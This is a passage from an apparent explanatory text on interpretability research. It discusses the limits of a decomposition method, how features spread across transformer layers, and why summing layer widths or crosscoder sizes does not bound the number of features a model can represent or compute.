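The method did not fully meet its own requirement, because a 320-step search could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal drastically changed the output. Each piece also belongs to a single weight matrix, so researchers must group pieces from different layers before they can identify a mechanism that crosses layers. The finding about attention heads concerns spreading within a layer, so it does not establish how often MLPs in different layers share a feature.

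### The missing capacity bound

Existing theory gives bounds on how many features can be read from one activation vector of a given width. Shi and colleagues found no published bound for features spread over several layers.

Adding the widths of the layers would not provide a bound. In a model with 18 layers and a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, a crosscoder reads 18,000 numbers for each token, but if the layers added nothing, these would be 18 copies of the same 1,000 numbers. The model's own branches also never read all 18,000 together, because at each position a branch can read only the current sum. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that anyone stating a bound must specify whether it assumes joint access to several layers' activations or only to the state that one layer passes to the next.

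The number of features a model can compute is a separate question. If each MLP has 4,000 neurons, the 18 layers have 72,000 in total, while the stream has only 1,000 dimensions. Neurons in different layers can also contribute to the same feature. A bound on the number of computable features would have to account for how later neurons depend on earlier ones. The number of entries in a crosscoder is not such a bound, because the researcher chooses it before training.
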